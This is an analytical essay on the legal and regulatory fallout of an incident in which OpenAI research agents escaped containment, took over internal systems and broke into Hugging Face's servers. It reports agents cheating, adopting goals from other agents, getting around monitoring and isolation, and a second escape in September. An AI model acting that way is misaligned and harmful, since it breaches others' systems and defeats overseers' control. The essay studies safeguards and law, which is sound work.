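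OpenAI's hardest decision to defend is restarting this kind of evaluation on July 7, two days after it opened a security incident. By then, agents had taken over one of its own systems. In the company's favour, staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Whether the restart was reckless depends partly on whether a court may combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury do that to a bank that had failed to report large cash transactions. Other courts have been wary of using this method to prove a guilty state of mind. If a court did use it, OpenAI would be treated as having known about the May, June and July warnings, even if no single employee knew about all of them.

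The most important decision may have come before any of these dates, when OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these evaluations. The software reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, and OpenAI was already using it on much of its training and most internal coding. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

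In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing being monitored. If the evaluation used $2 million of computing, monitoring would have cost about $400,000. Under the Hand formula, that is worth paying if it removes a 1-in-50 chance of a $20 million break-in. A company that was testing the models that were best at hacking, with their safeguards off, should probably have estimated a higher chance.

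The case also makes Lior's question about foreseeability easier to answer. After May 26, OpenAI had a specific warning from its own models in its own laboratory, in addition to general warnings about misaligned AI.

### Management failure or misalignment?

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They describe the episode as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards", and think an investigation that starts with the model's behaviour helps the company's defence. People at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules and resumed the runs. On this view, a prosecutor or regulator needs no new theory of AI.

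OpenAI's account contains most of the same facts but puts more emphasis on the models' behaviour. OpenAI lists four kinds of misbehaviour, including cheating and adopting goals from other agents, and says that training had reinforced some of the cheating. The company also concedes that it left safeguards off and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

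Some critics think OpenAI made the problem sound too ordinary in its postmortem of the HuggingFace hack. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company is wrong to think its problem is "mostly prosaic."

OpenAI's own experiments give some support to both sides. When it repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold, so a precaution OpenAI already had would have made the accident much less likely. But in the original run, some agents recognised that the break-in was wrong and refused to join, while others had doubts but went ahead when another agent told them to. Nobody at OpenAI had predicted which agents would refuse, and managers could not have closed that gap in engineering knowledge by paying more attention.

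A second escape makes it hard to accept Nguyen and colleagues' claim that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. On September 20, after two months of repairs, another research model gained limited access to the internet. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had said staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. If this alert counted as severe, they missed that target by a wide margin. Still, nobody outside seems to have suffered serious harm, and this time OpenAI halted its most capable models for eleven days.

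Isolation failed twice, but the second time somebody was watching and the company stopped. Law could have influenced the decisions of June 27 and July 7, because they did not depend on knowing how to build a model that never cheats. The engineers are right that no threat would have given OpenAI that knowledge.

### A reporting law that did not apply

California already had a law on frontier AI accidents, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

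The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Did the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No. The law means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
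| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was physically hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind comes closest. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the company had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But getting around controls is not quite the same as deceiving the company that built them, and the state would also have had to find that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded from this definition in July that it owed no report.

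A driverless taxi company must tell federal regulators about a crash that does a few thousand dollars' worth of damage. An AI company whose models had broken into another company's servers had no comparable duty under SB 53, which mostly requires reports only after somebody has been hurt.

SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the case. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it listed a model acting on its own as one example. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the first one. Wiener is not neutral, but the difference between the two definitions supports him on this point.

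A report might have prevented the break-in, but only if the duty to report had begun early enough. If it had begun when models first reached the internet, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen at the end of May, six weeks before the break-in. Someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and send it to the state, which might have informed the people who still did not know about it in July. A report required only after the attack on Hugging Face began would have come too late.

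In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover agents taking over the developer's own systems, as they did in early July, even though such takeovers are early warnings.

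European law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, because OpenAI never released it. A European regulator might have authority over the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for both laws, covers externally deployed models but covers internal ones only "in some cases".

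Lawmakers wrote both of these rules mainly for products, and more or less assumed that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when the public can use it. But in July the danger came from a model that had never been available to customers.

### Investigators and the law on hacking

Nguyen and colleagues report that by early November the incident had led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They list no European inquiry. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, three weeks after the break-in.

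California sued OpenAI on November 16, and no court has ruled on the state's allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges more than 80 escapes from containment (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

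California sued under its unfair competition law and its 1872 public nuisance statute rather than under SB 53. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that everybody shares, such as clean water or a clear road. Applying the nuisance statute to an AI laboratory stretches the law, but a nuisance claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to cause harm.

The penalties may be small. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 escapes would cost at most $200,000 if the court counted each as one violation. The total could be far higher if it counted a violation for each customer who saw a misleading safety statement. The state has also asked for a court order requiring safeguards, which would matter more. The judge would in effect be writing a safety rule for one company, after an accident and without a regulator's staff.

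Prosecutors would have more trouble using hacking laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and California's computer-crime statute requires that a person do so knowingly. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on purpose, to the extent that an agent can have purposes, but a model is not a person who can be guilty of a crime, and no employee told the agents to go there.

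The law has dealt with an accident of this kind before. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer across the early internet. He meant it to be harmless, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed thousands of machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute required only that he intend the access, not the damage.

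Unlike Morris, who wanted his program to enter other people's computers, OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in. A prosecutor might argue that after June 27 the company was willfully blind, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge. But that requires someone to believe a fact is highly probable and take steps to avoid confirming it, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did so. A human hacker who did what the agents did would very likely go to prison. The law on hacking therefore reaches the person who means to break in but misses the company that lets it happen, much as the common argument says law in general does. Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill would partly close that gap.

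### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI began making changes within days of the discovery. It paused research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, and restored them one at a time. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind that produced the July model.

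OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18 and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), describes the company's current safeguards. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. It monitors everything its frontier research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model also has to pass a safety review before employees use it outside the research environment, and another before release.

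These changes move up the hierarchy of controls. In June, a tired or busy person had to decide that an alert was serious enough to stop an expensive test. Now the work stops automatically until someone decides to restart it. OpenAI does not say that its barriers are impossible to breach, and 35 seconds could be a long time for a model that works quickly.

It is not obvious what made OpenAI do all this, but no law required it. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be extremely good at hacking, and mentioned no legal reasons. Most of the work was also under way long before California sued.

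OpenAI also had good engineering reasons to take precautions. The agents had broken into its research systems as well as Hugging Face's, at one point gaining full control of a research cluster, and the company needed somewhere safe to train Astra. Its precautions therefore protected itself as well as others. An AI company in that position has a selfish reason to be careful, a little like a driver who could die in a crash.

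Yet the same engineers had most of the same tools in June. They knew how to monitor a model's reasoning but chose not to spend resources on doing so in these tests. An accident that Hugging Face had already made public changed their judgement. They were embarrassed and learned from the accident in the same week, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the two.

OpenAI also faced some legal pressure. Two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and a company can act to prevent a law as well as to obey one. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators on the day California sued and published its new safeguards two days later. The timing proves little because such arrangements take weeks to prepare, although a company can choose when to announce them. Lawyers rarely advise a client to write that it fixed something because it feared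 a lawsuit, so a company's failure to mention the law isn't strong evidence that the law had no influence.

The improvements probably came mainly from engineering judgement and concern for reputation, with legal threats a lesser influence. That would count against the claim that companies improve only when a court or regulator forces them to. It is also a poor model for prevention, because the improvements began only after a break-in at another company.

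By October OpenAI was itself asking for legal requirements, urging governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to make developers secure the systems they control. Such rules would bind its competitors, which is one reason to want them, but they would also bind OpenAI. At present SB 53 makes a developer follow its published safety framework, but the developer may rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So unless a court or legislature intervenes, OpenAI could drop the new safeguards if they become expensive.
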